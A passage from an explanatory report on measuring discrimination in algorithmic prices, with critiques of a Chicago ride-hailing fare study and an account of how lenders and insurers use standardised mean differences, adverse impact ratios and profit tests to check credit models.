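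Uber answered that correlation is not causation and that the study had left out relevant factors, such as land use, trip purpose and time of day. Lu reported that Lyft first responded similarly and welcomed research on unintentional discrimination. Lyft later told Salon that the analysis was "deeply flawed". It objected that neither the researchers nor the companies had data on actual riders, and that race is not a factor in pricing. It also noted that the study found the strongest associations with speed and demand.

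Pandey and Caliskan's claim of disparate impact does not depend on the algorithm using race, because disparate impact requires no intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which they cite, an employer's exams put African American workers at a disadvantage without mentioning race. Similarly, a fare that depends only on time, distance and demand can still cost one group more.

Uber's objection is stronger, because the study looks at demand and trip time separately but never compares fares while holding them constant. The cause of a disparity can also matter in a disparate-impact case. Pandey and Caliskan explain that a company may defend a disparity as the result of a business necessity, but it may still be liable if another method would serve the same purpose without the disparity. *Griggs* concerned employment, so whether that test applies to ride fares is a separate legal question.

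### Who pays the higher fares?

Lyft's complaint about missing rider data is also fair. Block Club Chicago interviewed Jenny Lee, who lives in Lakeview East and visits schools on the West and South Sides for an arts education non-profit. Even short rides there cost her $20 to $30, compared with about $12 near home. Those fares count towards the averages of the neighbourhoods she visits, although she doesn't live there and her employer pays for the rides.

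When the racial makeup of riders differs from that of residents, white riders can pay more on average even though fares are higher in mostly non-white neighbourhoods. Suppose fares are $2.50 per mile in a mostly white tract and $3.00 in a mostly non-white one, and each tract has 100 riders travelling the same distance. If 60 of the riders in the first tract and 70 in the second are white, white riders pay an average of $2.77 per mile and non-white riders $2.71. Leccese also warns that most ride-hailing users in a mostly Black area could be white. A higher price there can still harm Black residents, including those who stop using the service or never start.

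Pandey and Caliskan acknowledge that a rider's race or age cannot be inferred from the neighbourhood, but they also write that their method uses bias across neighbourhoods "to test bias on individual demographics", which the trip data do not allow. Only 14 per cent of the rides were in majority non-white neighbourhoods, but each of those tracts counts as much as a tract downtown, so the tract averages do not show how much extra people paid in total.

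### Neighbouring tracts

Adjacent tracts resemble one another, so the study's p-values are probably too small. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the tracts form groups of 15 neighbours, each group lies entirely on one side of the threshold, and fares within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimated gap is then larger by a factor of

1 + (15 − 1) × 0.5 = 8

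This is equivalent to having only about 145 independent tracts, which raises the standard error from 0.1 to about 0.28. The dropoff result for race, −0.32, would then be little more than one standard error from zero and could easily be chance. The result for age, 0.69, would be about 2.4 standard errors from zero and would probably still be distinguishable from it.

The true correlation may be weaker or stronger than 0.5, but analysts can allow for it. Paithankar and colleagues allowed for correlation across both time and New York's taxi zones when calculating their margins of error. Leccese allowed for correlation among trips between the same two areas and found that the Chicago results still held.

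### Later studies of Chicago fares

None of the later studies repeats the effect-size calculation by neighbourhood, although Pandey and Caliskan published their code. Several do deal with trip length or time more directly. *Chicago Ridehail Charts*, which uses trips from the first Thursday of each month, identifies O'Hare airport, the Loop and the Near North Side as areas where fares exceed its fitted time-and-distance tariff. In May 2026, rush-hour trips also cost more than the tariff. This looks more like a premium for busy places and times than for poor or non-white neighbourhoods, though a smaller premium elsewhere would be easy to miss next to these large ones.

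Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, divided what passengers paid by the time they spent in the car. In 2019, an hour of driving on trips that began in the central region cost $60, compared with $56 in the cheapest region, the Northwest Side. By 2023, the central figure was $95, while the Far Southwest Side, where prices were lowest, was at $73. (One caption puts the Far Southwest Side at about $30, but the higher figure fits the gap of 30 to 40 per cent that the researchers report.)

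By 2023, rides in the far south of the city were cheaper per hour than rides in the centre. This does not contradict the higher fares per mile in 2019, because the year and the unit are both different. Part of the gap comes from city taxes, which the totals include. Since January 2020, the city has charged $3.00 on daytime rides that start or end downtown and $1.25 on other rides. On a 15-minute trip, the extra $1.75 adds $7 to the hourly figure.

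Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, trained a model on about 81 million ride-hailing trips to imitate the companies' pricing, then used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost on the apps. The estimated fare was clearly below the taxi fare for about 15 per cent of trips and clearly above it for 0.9 per cent, so they found no good evidence that the apps overcharge relative to taxis. The model's typical error was over $5, so the estimates could miss a modest difference on a single trip. The study did not compare neighbourhoods by race or income, but the same method could be used to check whether the saving is smaller in some of them.

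Leccese used Chicago's January 2020 tax increase to study how prices respond to a known change in costs. The tax, previously $0.72 on every ride, rose by $2.28 for downtown trips and by $0.53 for the rest. Leccese compared prices in the 29 weekdays before and after the change, and used the same period a year earlier to adjust for seasonal changes. Prices for rides to the Loop rose by $2.44 from Black areas and $1.99 from White areas, or 107 and 87 per cent of the tax increase. Across all trips, prices rose by 162 per cent of the tax increase for Black areas and 106 per cent for White areas.

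Access to other transport seems to explain part of the difference. For trips to the Loop, the price rise was about 29 cents smaller for each additional train station per square mile. Riders with few alternatives are less likely to give up a ride when the price goes up, so a company can pass on more of the cost to them. This result is better evidence about pricing than the gap in fares per mile, because it measures the response to one change and adjusts for trip length. It does not isolate the software's effect, since drivers can also respond by moving to other areas, and it covers only the first few weeks after the change, before the pandemic.

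### Different prices for the same route

Averages by area also miss price differences between people who request the same ride. The apps now show an upfront price, calculated for each trip before the rider books. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) compared prices that 174 volunteers checked on Uber and Lyft in March and April 2026, mostly within six minutes of one another. On the 30 routes tested remotely, the median difference between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4 percent. For one five-mile Lyft ride in Atlanta, 37 people recorded prices within the same minute. Before discounts, most saw either about $12.93 or $14.99. After discounts, prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

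Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) objects that demand and driver availability change within seconds, so these were not the same trips. It adds that over 80 per cent of the pre-discount fares Uber was shown were within 5 per cent of the median. Both descriptions can be true, because a few outliers and discounts can produce a wide range even when most prices are close together. Consumer Reports did not control for driver supply, and its test compared individual volunteers, not racial or age groups.

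Both companies deny using personal data to set base fares but acknowledge using it to target discounts. Two neighbours could therefore pay different amounts for reasons that census data would not show. Uber also says that its upfront price may change if a driver is likely to need more time to reach the rider. If that raises the price, it is close to the mechanism that Pandey and Caliskan suspected, in which people pay more where drivers are scarce. Chicago's public records cannot confirm this because, as *Chicago Ridehail Charts* notes, they do not include drivers' travel time to pickups.

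## What is gained and lost when a price gap is divided by a standard deviation?

Consumer Reports and Leccese gave price differences in dollars or per cent, whereas Pandey and Caliskan gave their main results in standard deviations. Standardising has advantages, but some of the usual arguments for effect sizes apply equally to the raw price gap.

Having more trips increases statistical significance but does not by itself widen the price gap, whether the gap is measured in cents or in standard deviations. Outsiders can calculate either measure from public records, without access to the pricing software.

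Dividing a price gap by a standard deviation puts it on a common scale with gaps measured in other units. Suppose that people in one group pay $1 more for a ride and wait 40 seconds longer for the car. Dollars can't be compared directly with seconds, but if the gaps are 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, the groups are further apart in waiting time than in price. A common scale also lets researchers pool studies that used different units. An article in The Psychologist lists such pooling and comparisons among the benefits of effect sizes.

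An effect size also shows how much two groups overlap, which the gap in dollars alone doesn't. If fares follow bell curves, a d of 0.2 means that a random ride from the more expensive group costs more than a random ride from the cheaper group 56 per cent of the time.

Percentages are another way to remove the units. A gap of 20 cents on a fare of $2.50 per mile is 8 per cent, which readers can compare with a percentage gap in insurance premiums or in fares charged in another currency. But percentages need a scale with a true zero, as fares have. Credit scores lack one, so a score of 800 does not mean twice the creditworthiness of 400.

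### Prices already have a unit

Standardising loses little information for response times and cosines, because nobody knows how much harm a given difference in milliseconds or cosines represents. It loses more for fares, because the extra dollars are themselves the cost to riders. Riders can compare an extra dollar, but not 0.2 standard deviations, with the price of a bus ticket or an hour's pay.

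The American Psychological Association, quoted in the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*, usually recommends unstandardised measures when the units mean something in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day. *Standardized or simple effect size* (Baguley, 2009) makes the same case for most psychological research. Raw gaps do not depend on how much the data vary, usually mean more to readers, and take fewer steps to calculate, which leaves less room for mistakes. Baguley quotes the statistician John Tukey, who thought being "so disinterested in our variables that we do not care about their units" was hardly desirable.

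### Rides or neighbourhoods?

Standardising a price gap requires choosing which prices to use for the standard deviation. Suppose fares average $2.70 per mile in one group of neighbourhoods and $2.50 in another, and individual rides within each group have a standard deviation of $1.00. Then d = 0.20/1.00 = 0.2. If the analyst first averages the fares in each neighbourhood, as Pandey and Caliskan did, most of the variation between rides cancels out. The averages might have a standard deviation of only $0.25, which gives d = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The gap is 20 cents in both cases, but by Cohen's benchmarks the first effect is small and the second is large.

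Both figures are correct, but one compares neighbourhoods and the other compares rides. With d = 0.8, a random neighbourhood in the more expensive group has a higher average fare than a random neighbourhood in the cheaper group 71 per cent of the time. A random ride in the more expensive group costs more than a random ride in the cheaper group 56 per cent of the time. If Chicago's fares also varied four times as much between rides as between tracts, and the gap stayed the same, the study's effect size of −0.32 for non-white residents would become −0.08 for individual rides.

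Using averages also weakens the claim that an effect size does not grow with the number of records. Suppose lasting differences between neighbourhoods have a standard deviation of 15 cents, and each average comes from 25 rides. Chance then adds variation of about $1.00/√25 = 20 cents, making the combined standard deviation √(15² + 20²) = 25 cents. With 2,500 rides per neighbourhood, chance adds only 2 cents, so the combined standard deviation falls to about 15 cents and the same price gap gives a larger effect size.

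| Divisor | Standard deviation | d for a 20-cent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rides | $1.00 | 0.2 |
| Neighbourhood averages, 25 rides each | $0.25 | 0.8 |
| Neighbourhood averages, 2,500 rides each | $0.15 | 1.3 |

The Chicago study averaged tens of thousands of trips per tract, so this would have mainly affected the tracts with the fewest trips. It could matter a great deal in a smaller city or a shorter study.

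The design of a study can also change the divisor. If a tester requests the same route on two phones at the same moment, most of the variation in fares disappears, because both prices are for the same trip. The differences between the phones might have a standard deviation of only 25 cents, so a 20-cent gap would again give 0.8. Baguley notes that a d calculated from paired measurements is typically much higher than one from separate groups. The paper illustrates a similar problem with partial eta-squared, which measures how much variation an effect explains after the analyst sets aside other known sources. For one set of reading times, partial eta-squared was 7.1 per cent when Baguley treated the times as repeated measurements of the same people and 3.7 per cent when Baguley treated them as measurements of different people.

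The standard deviation of individual ride prices is the better divisor for a claim about what riders pay, while the standard deviation of neighbourhood averages suits a claim about places. Mixing the two is especially risky when researchers pool studies. Two studies with the same 20-cent gap could have effect sizes of 0.2 and 0.8, so their results would appear to conflict, and the average of 0.5 would not describe either study.

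### Adding random variation

Now suppose the company adds an independent random amount to every fare, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1.00 per mile. The average gap between the groups is still 20 cents per mile. But the variances of independent amounts add, so the standard deviation rises to √(1² + 1²) = $1.41 and d falls to 0.20/1.41 = 0.14. The measured bias has fallen by almost a third, although the disadvantaged group still pays the same amount on average.

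Psychologists know this problem as unreliability. A short questionnaire gives noisier scores than a long one, so the same true difference produces a smaller d. Baguley gives a correction:

corrected d = observed d / √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance that does not come from measurement error. Passengers actually pay the random surcharge in their fares, so there is no error to correct. If the surcharge were measurement error, the reliability would be 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the correction would turn 0.14 back into 0.2. The rounding of fares in Chicago's records, however, is measurement error. On one-mile trips, it could lower a d of 0.2 to about 0.16, but on five-mile trips it would hardly change d.

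Differences in spread can reverse a ranking. Baguley cites Buchner and Mayr, who measured how much people slow down when responding to a sound they have just ignored. Older adults slowed down by 86 milliseconds and younger ones by 53, but the older adults' times also varied more, so their effect size was smaller (0.58 compared with 0.83). Similarly, a ride-hailing company with a price gap of 30 cents and a standard deviation of $1.50 would have a d of 0.2. A rival with a gap of 20 cents and a standard deviation of 50 cents would have a d of 0.4 and appear twice as biased by this measure, although its disadvantaged riders lose less money.

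It could be said in defence of d that a gap matters less when prices vary so much that riders in both groups often pay more or less than each other. That is reasonable for a single ride, but the random part tends to cancel out over many rides while the gap adds up. Over 100 five-mile rides, a gap of 20 cents per mile costs a rider $100. If the other variation is independent from ride to ride, the standard deviation of the total is 5 × $1.00 × √100 = $50. So d is 0.2 for one ride and 2.0 for a hundred. (The increase is smaller if some people always travel on expensive routes, because that part of the variation does not cancel.)

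Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, make a similar point with baseball. The psychologist Robert Abelson had calculated that a batter's skill correlates at only about 0.056 with success in a single turn at bat. But a major-league player bats about 550 times a season, enough for skill to help decide which teams reach the playoffs. Funder and Ozer acknowledge that small psychological effects do not always build up, for instance because people get used to a repeated experience. Overcharges always build up, because each one adds to the total amount overpaid.

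### When a few riders pay most of the gap

An average difference of 20 cents per mile could mean that everybody in one group pays 20 cents more, or that a few people pay far more and the rest pay the same as the other group. The table compares three cases. In each, the other group's fares have a standard deviation of $1.00.

| Fares in the disadvantaged group | Average gap | Pooled standard deviation | d |
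|---|---|---|---|
| Every ride costs 20 cents more per mile | $0.20 | $1.00 | 0.20 |
| One ride in 20 costs $4 more per mile | $0.20 | $1.17 | 0.17 |
| One ride in 50 costs $10 more per mile | $0.20 | $1.41 | 0.14 |

The extreme fares increase the standard deviation, so d gets smaller as the harm falls on fewer people. On a five-mile trip, the affected passenger in the last row pays an extra $50. An analyst who deleted such fares as outliers would remove the whole gap.

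The raw gap doesn't help here either, because it is 20 cents in every row. It can also be zero when some people are much worse off. If one ride in 20 costs $3.80 more per mile and the others cost 20 cents less, the averages are equal and d is zero, but a rider charged the higher rate pays $19 extra for a five-mile trip. This difference is visible only in the distribution of fares.

### From d to acceptance rates

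Many systems use a cut-off instead of setting a price. A bank may approve applicants whose credit scores are above 600, or an employer may interview the top tenth on a test. The adverse impact ratio compares how often two groups get the favourable decision:

adverse impact ratio = acceptance rate of one group / acceptance rate of the reference group

If an employer accepts 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule in the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies compare each group's rate with the highest group's and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may also count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying, while a larger one may not count if it is based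 on small numbers and is not statistically significant. An employer can still defend a test that has adverse impact as a business necessity.

The ratio depends on the cut-off as well as on d. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the employer accepts a share q of the reference group, then

adverse impact ratio = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d) / q

Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ finds the point for a given share. For q = 10 per cent, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the reference group's mean. If d = 0.5, it is 1.78 standard deviations above the other group's mean, and only 3.7 per cent of that group scores above it. The ratio of the two groups' shares is 3.7/10 = 0.37. Here are the results for three cut-offs, all with d = 0.5.

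| Reference group accepted | Other group accepted | Adverse impact ratio | Other group's rejection rate compared with reference group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 1.07 times |
| 50% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 1.38 times |
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.87 | 2.17 times |

No single value of d can stand in for the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates also depends on how many people are accepted. With a medium effect, the ratio is far below four-fifths when few people are accepted and above it when nearly everyone is. A ratio of exactly four-fifths corresponds to a d of 0.12 when 10 per cent of the reference group is accepted, 0.25 when 50 per cent is, and 0.70 when 90 per cent is.

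The last column gives the opposite impression. With 90 per cent of the reference group accepted, the employer passes the rule, although it rejects people in the other group more than twice as often as people in the reference group. The acceptance ratio seems more informative for something scarce, but the rejection ratio is more informative for something almost everyone has, such as a bank account, because the harm is in being turned away.

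*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) gives a larger table of such ratios for employers planning a selection test, and shows that the ratio is unstable in small samples. Suppose an employer picks 30 people from 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority. Even if the groups' true averages are equal, the ratio will be below 0.8 about 24 per cent of the time. If d is 0.5, it will still be 0.8 or higher about 12 per cent of the time. In the simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006), the rule also often signalled adverse impact where the groups did not differ.

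Employers sometimes add a second test on which the groups score equally. Many people expect this to halve the gap, but a 1997 formula by Sackett and Jill Ellingson shows otherwise. For two standardised tests with equal weight and a correlation of r between them,

combined d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2r)

If the first test has a d of 1.0 and the second has a d of zero and is unrelated to the first, the combined d is 1/√2 = 0.71. Adding a third, fourth and fifth unrelated test like the second would lower it to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. Combining tests can also widen the gap, since two unrelated tests with d values of 1.0 and 0.8 give a combined d of 1.27. The 1997 paper *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* found that adding low-gap tests to an ability test substantially reduced the gap, but that most combinations still failed the four-fifths rule.

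Here d falls from 1.0 to 0.71 for the same reason that it fell from 0.2 to 0.14 when the company made its fares more random. But for the employer's test, the change in d reflects a real change in who gets hired. If half of the reference group is accepted, the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.48. Applicants need to score above the cut-off, and the number of people near the cut-off depends on the spread. Dividing by a standard deviation therefore makes much more sense for a score that ranks people than for a price they pay.

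The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to do so in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, would still ban unjustified disparate impact. FindLaw reports that the Justice Department said in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. Former EEOC leaders disagree, replying that the Supreme Court has long treated the law's disparate-impact provisions as enforceable, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

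### The wider argument over standardising

Funder and Ozer defend effect sizes as long as researchers explain what the numbers mean. They reject Cohen's labels, which they say Cohen later regretted, and suggest comparing a result with a familiar effect. They use correlations. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, close to the 0.11 they cite for the link between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose and sneezing.

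Such a comparison gives readers some idea of an effect's size on an unfamiliar psychological scale, but it is less useful for fares. It means that a ride's neighbourhood group predicts its price about as poorly as taking the pill predicts relief, which doesn't help anyone decide whether 20 cents per mile is too much. Funder and Ozer also suggest working out the concrete consequences, and when the outcome is a price, that means going back to the raw gap.

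Götz and colleagues defended small effects by comparing psychology with genetics, where many small influences add up. In reply, Primbs and colleagues (2022) warned that this reasoning could become a justification for every small effect, and advised judging effects relative to other effects. With prices, researchers can at least check the accumulation by adding up what people paid over a year.

Discover's *Are Effect Sizes in Psychology Meaningless?* describes a more radical objection from the psychologist Nick Broers. He compared two experiments that measured appreciation, one on a 5-point scale and the other on a 20-point scale, an apparently arbitrary difference. He concluded that effect sizes have no meaning outside the design that produced them. That goes too far for prices, because a dollar is the same unit in every study. But part of the objection still applies, since even a gap in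 dollars depends on which trips the researchers include.

*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* warns against assuming that standardising makes a comparison meaningful. Baguley agrees, but accepts standardising to compare similar effects measured in different units when no better common scale exists. Money can sometimes provide a better scale. In the earlier example, one group paid $1 more and waited 40 seconds longer. If riders value their time at $18 an hour, the extra wait costs them 20 cents. The effect sizes, 0.2 for price and 0.4 for waiting, made waiting look like the bigger problem, but in money the price gap is five times as large.

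### What to report beside d

The raw gap should come first, with the average price, so that readers can judge the gap both as an amount and as a proportion of the average price. A description of the divisor should follow, because readers can't interpret "d = 0.8" without knowing whether the standard deviation came from rides, neighbourhoods or repeated quotes for one trip, and whether it was the pooled or the overall one.

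Baguley also recommends a confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the gap. Its width again depends on the unit. Suppose each group has 50 neighbourhoods with 2,500 rides each. If all 125,000 rides in a group were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 20-cent gap would be less than one cent. But if researchers want to draw conclusions about neighbourhoods like these, they have only 50 averages in each group. These have a standard deviation of about 15 cents, which makes the margin about 6 cents. A full result might read: "Fares were 20 cents per mile higher (95 per cent interval 14 to 26 cents), or 8 per cent above an average of $2.50. Relative to the $1.00 standard deviation of individual rides within the groups, d was 0.2."

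*What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), the consultancy CRA's guide to testing credit models, recommends looking at the whole distribution of scores as well as the standardised difference. It plots the share of each group that would be approved at every possible cut-off. In one example, 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would be approved at a threshold of 600, and readers can find the adverse impact ratio for any other threshold on the same chart.

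For fares, a few percentiles would show much of how the gap is spread across rides. If one ride in 50 costs one group $10 more per mile, and ordinary fares follow a bell curve around $2.50 per mile, the two groups' median fares differ by only 3 cents per mile. But 99 per cent of rides cost less than $4.83 per mile in one group and less than $12.50 in the other.

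## How do lenders and insurance regulators use the standardised difference?

US lenders use the standardised mean difference to check whether their credit models disadvantage some groups. They adopted it to comply with discrimination law, independently of research on implicit bias. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out that lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for nearly 50 years, and have used algorithms for most of that time. Their compliance programmes are therefore probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness work in practice.

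The Fair Housing Act of 1968 imposes this duty for home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 imposes it for credit of every kind. Under both laws, reviewers checking a credit model for disparate impact have traditionally asked whether the model disadvantages a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether another model could meet that need with less disadvantage. The standardised difference helps answer only the first of these questions.

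### From interest rates to a standardised gap

The most detailed public example is a review of Upstart, a company whose machine-learning models assess and price personal loans for banks. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart's use of data on applicants' education could harm communities of colour. Upstart and the two groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the tests. Further reports with the same title followed in September 2022 and March 2024.

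For outcomes that can take many values, such as interest rates or risk scores, the monitor calculated a standardised mean difference, dividing by the overall standard deviation as in the Chicago study. For approvals and denials, it used the adverse impact ratio.

Suppose Black applicants get an average interest rate of 21 per cent, white applicants get 19.5 per cent, and the overall standard deviation is 6 percentage points. The standardised difference is 1.5/6 = 0.25. On a $10,000 loan repaid monthly over three years, the higher rate costs about $275 more.

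### Estimating who belongs to which group

Outside the mortgage market, lenders usually don't know their applicants' race. Most estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address:

chance of belonging to a group ∝ group's share of people with that surname × share of the group's members who live in that neighbourhood

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose 40 per cent of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The ratio is then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so the applicant has a 67 per cent chance of being Black.

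In the Upstart review, an applicant with a two-thirds probability of being Black and a one-third probability of being white counted as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. Other analysts assign each person to a single group, for example when the probability that they belong to it is above 80 per cent. In the Upstart data, sex was estimated from first names using that cut-off. Relman Colfax did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants, because BISG is too unreliable for them.

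Using estimated race can make a gap look much smaller than it is. Suppose all applicants are either Black or white, and half have an 80 per cent chance of being Black while the other half have a 20 per cent chance. If Black applicants pay 2 points more than white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, averages weighted by these probabilities differ by only 0.72 points. A true standardised difference of 0.30 would appear as 0.11. The estimate would be accurate if rates varied only with surname and neighbourhood, but credit records can differ by race even among neighbours. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that estimated race can lead analysts to understate racial disparities significantly.

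### When is a gap large enough to matter?

The monitor investigated a gap further only if it was both statistically significant, at the usual 0.05 level, and practically significant. To be practically significant, a gap in interest rates had to exceed 0.30 standard deviations, and an adverse impact ratio had to be below 0.90. Relman Colfax wrote that many lenders use these cut-offs internally. According to CRA, some practitioners treat a standardised difference above 0.3 as relatively large, but financial regulators have set no level.

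The monitor chose 0.90 instead of the four-fifths rule's 0.80 because developers can adjust an automated model and predict the effects more easily than an employer can adjust a hiring procedure and predict the effects. It justified 0.30 only by common practice. On Cohen's scale, 0.30 lies between a small and a medium effect.

The two cut-offs do not match, because the adverse impact ratio also depends on how many people the lender approves. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves.

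| Share of comparison group approved | Adverse impact ratio when the score gap is 0.30 | Score gap that gives a ratio of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The test on scores and the test on approvals agree only when the lender approves about 84 per cent of the comparison group. A more selective lender could pass the first and still fail the second.

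A practical cut-off also affects which alternative models a lender can adopt. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a new model raises the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If every statistically significant deterioration counted against a model, the lender might have to reject this one. With a cut-off of 0.90, the small change for women would not rule out the model.

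### Insurance

New York's Department of Financial Services suggested similar tests to insurers in its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which covers the use of AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Its list of possible metrics includes standardised mean differences, adverse impact ratios, the odds of denial, z-tests and t-tests. It also includes marginal effects, which measure how much a small change in one input alters the chance of a bad outcome, and ways of finding which variables cause a disparity. The department encouraged insurers to use several metrics and set no cut-off for the standardised difference. It expects an insurer that finds a disproportionate effect to look for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative.

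Insurers may have less practice than banks at testing for bias. One person whom Black and colleagues interviewed had not seen it done regularly in insurance and doubted that companies would do it unless the law required it.

### What the monitor found at Upstart

Upstart's software predicts how likely each applicant is to default or repay early, converts the prediction into an interest rate, and declines anyone whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. The monitor ran applicants from the first quarter of 2021 through these three stages, giving them all the same loan amount and term so that differences in the loans they requested would not affect the results.

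Black, Hispanic and female applicants had somewhat higher predicted risk and were offered higher interest rates, but every gap was below 0.30. The adverse impact ratio for approvals was below 0.90 only for Black applicants. In data from the third quarter of 2021, the ratio for Black applicants was again below 0.90, and the gap in their risk scores was above 0.30.

The interest-rate results are less reassuring than they look. When Relman Colfax compared models for the 2022 report, it measured rate gaps only among applicants whom both models approved. Upstart declines the applicants with the highest calculated rates, so anyone a model disadvantages severely enough is denied and left out of the rate comparison. The public reports also withhold many figures to protect business secrets, so readers cannot see how close the rate gaps came to 0.30.

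None of this showed that Upstart had broken the law. The monitor said that credit models often have a significant disparity for at least one group, and that such a finding only makes it necessary to look for alternatives.

### Comparing people with the same risk

A gap in interest rates may reflect real differences in the risk of default. The usual way to check is a regression, which estimates the gap among people with the same risk factors:

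interest rate = a + b × group + c₁ × first risk factor + c₂ × second risk factor + …

Here group is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, so b is the remaining gap in percentage points.

Suppose a lender sets rates using only credit scores and postcodes. An analyst who controls only for credit scores will attribute the effect of postcodes to race, while one who controls for both will find that b is zero, because two people with the same score and postcode always get the same rate. b would be zero even if postcodes did not predict repayment and the lender used them only to charge Black neighbourhoods more. Coots and colleagues make both criticisms. Online lenders may use thousands of variables that outsiders can't see, and controlling for all of them cannot reveal bias in a model that never uses race directly.

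The Upstart monitor therefore left out risk controls at the first step. A credit score may be a legitimate input, but another score might predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap between groups. An analyst who controls for the existing score would not discover that alternative.

### Comparing repayment with price

Analysts can look at what happened after the lender made the loans, which avoids having to decide which controls are legitimate. Comparing the groups' default rates can mislead, however. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2 per cent and most in another have a risk of 8 per cent, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

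The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender sets prices accurately, riskier borrowers pay more but also default more, so each group's loans should earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has charged that group too much for its risk.

Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. They combined each group's loans and repayments and calculated the annualised internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which the repayments exactly cover the amount lent. (A $1,000 loan that brings in a single payment of $1,083 a year later has a return of 8.3 per cent.)

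| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this test, Black borrowers and men got favourable prices for their level of risk, and women paid too much. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them, so the results can't be explained by the platform accepting lower returns from safer borrowers. To check whether some groups were simply better at shopping around, the researchers used data on 125,345 loan applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and they found a similar pattern.

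The most likely cause is inaccurate risk prediction. The platform did not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables. This model, which did not use race or sex, underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's own model made the same errors.

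Adding race and sex to the model corrected the predictions, but it would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Using these characteristics to set prices is illegal, and the researchers included the calculation only as an illustration. A lender could therefore make opposite changes depending on whether it used the profit test or the standardised difference. Matching prices more closely to risk would have made Black borrowers' loans more expensive, while a lender seeking a smaller gap would try to make them cheaper.

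The profit test covers only people who received loans, so it cannot detect discrimination in approvals. It also takes each borrower's repayment record as given, although a high interest rate can make a loan harder to repay. The study's evidence comes from one platform and relies on estimates of borrowers' race. Still, the profit test checks whether a group is overcharged for its risk, which a standardised gap in interest rates cannot show, because women could have lower average rates than men and still be overcharged.

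### Are the predictions equally accurate?

Analysts can also check a score's predictions against actual defaults. A made-up example in CRA's guide sorts borrowers into ten bands by credit score. In the lowest band, 80 per cent of group 1 and 90 per cent of group 2 default. In the highest, the figures are 15 and 20 per cent. Group 2 defaults more often in every band, so the score understates its members' risk and works in their favour. This can happen even if the lender approves group 2 so much less often that the adverse impact ratio is below 0.8.

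The most common summary of predictive accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. This is the probability of superiority, calculated between defaulters and repayers instead of between two demographic groups. A model with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing.

Equal AUCs do not guarantee fair prices. If a model added two percentage points to every woman's predicted risk, the ranking among women and their AUC would stay the same, but all of them would pay more. In the fintech study, adding race and sex raised the overall AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, even though it corrected a noticeable error in the predictions for Black borrowers. Analysts therefore also need to compare predicted and actual default rates within each group.

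### The search for a fairer model

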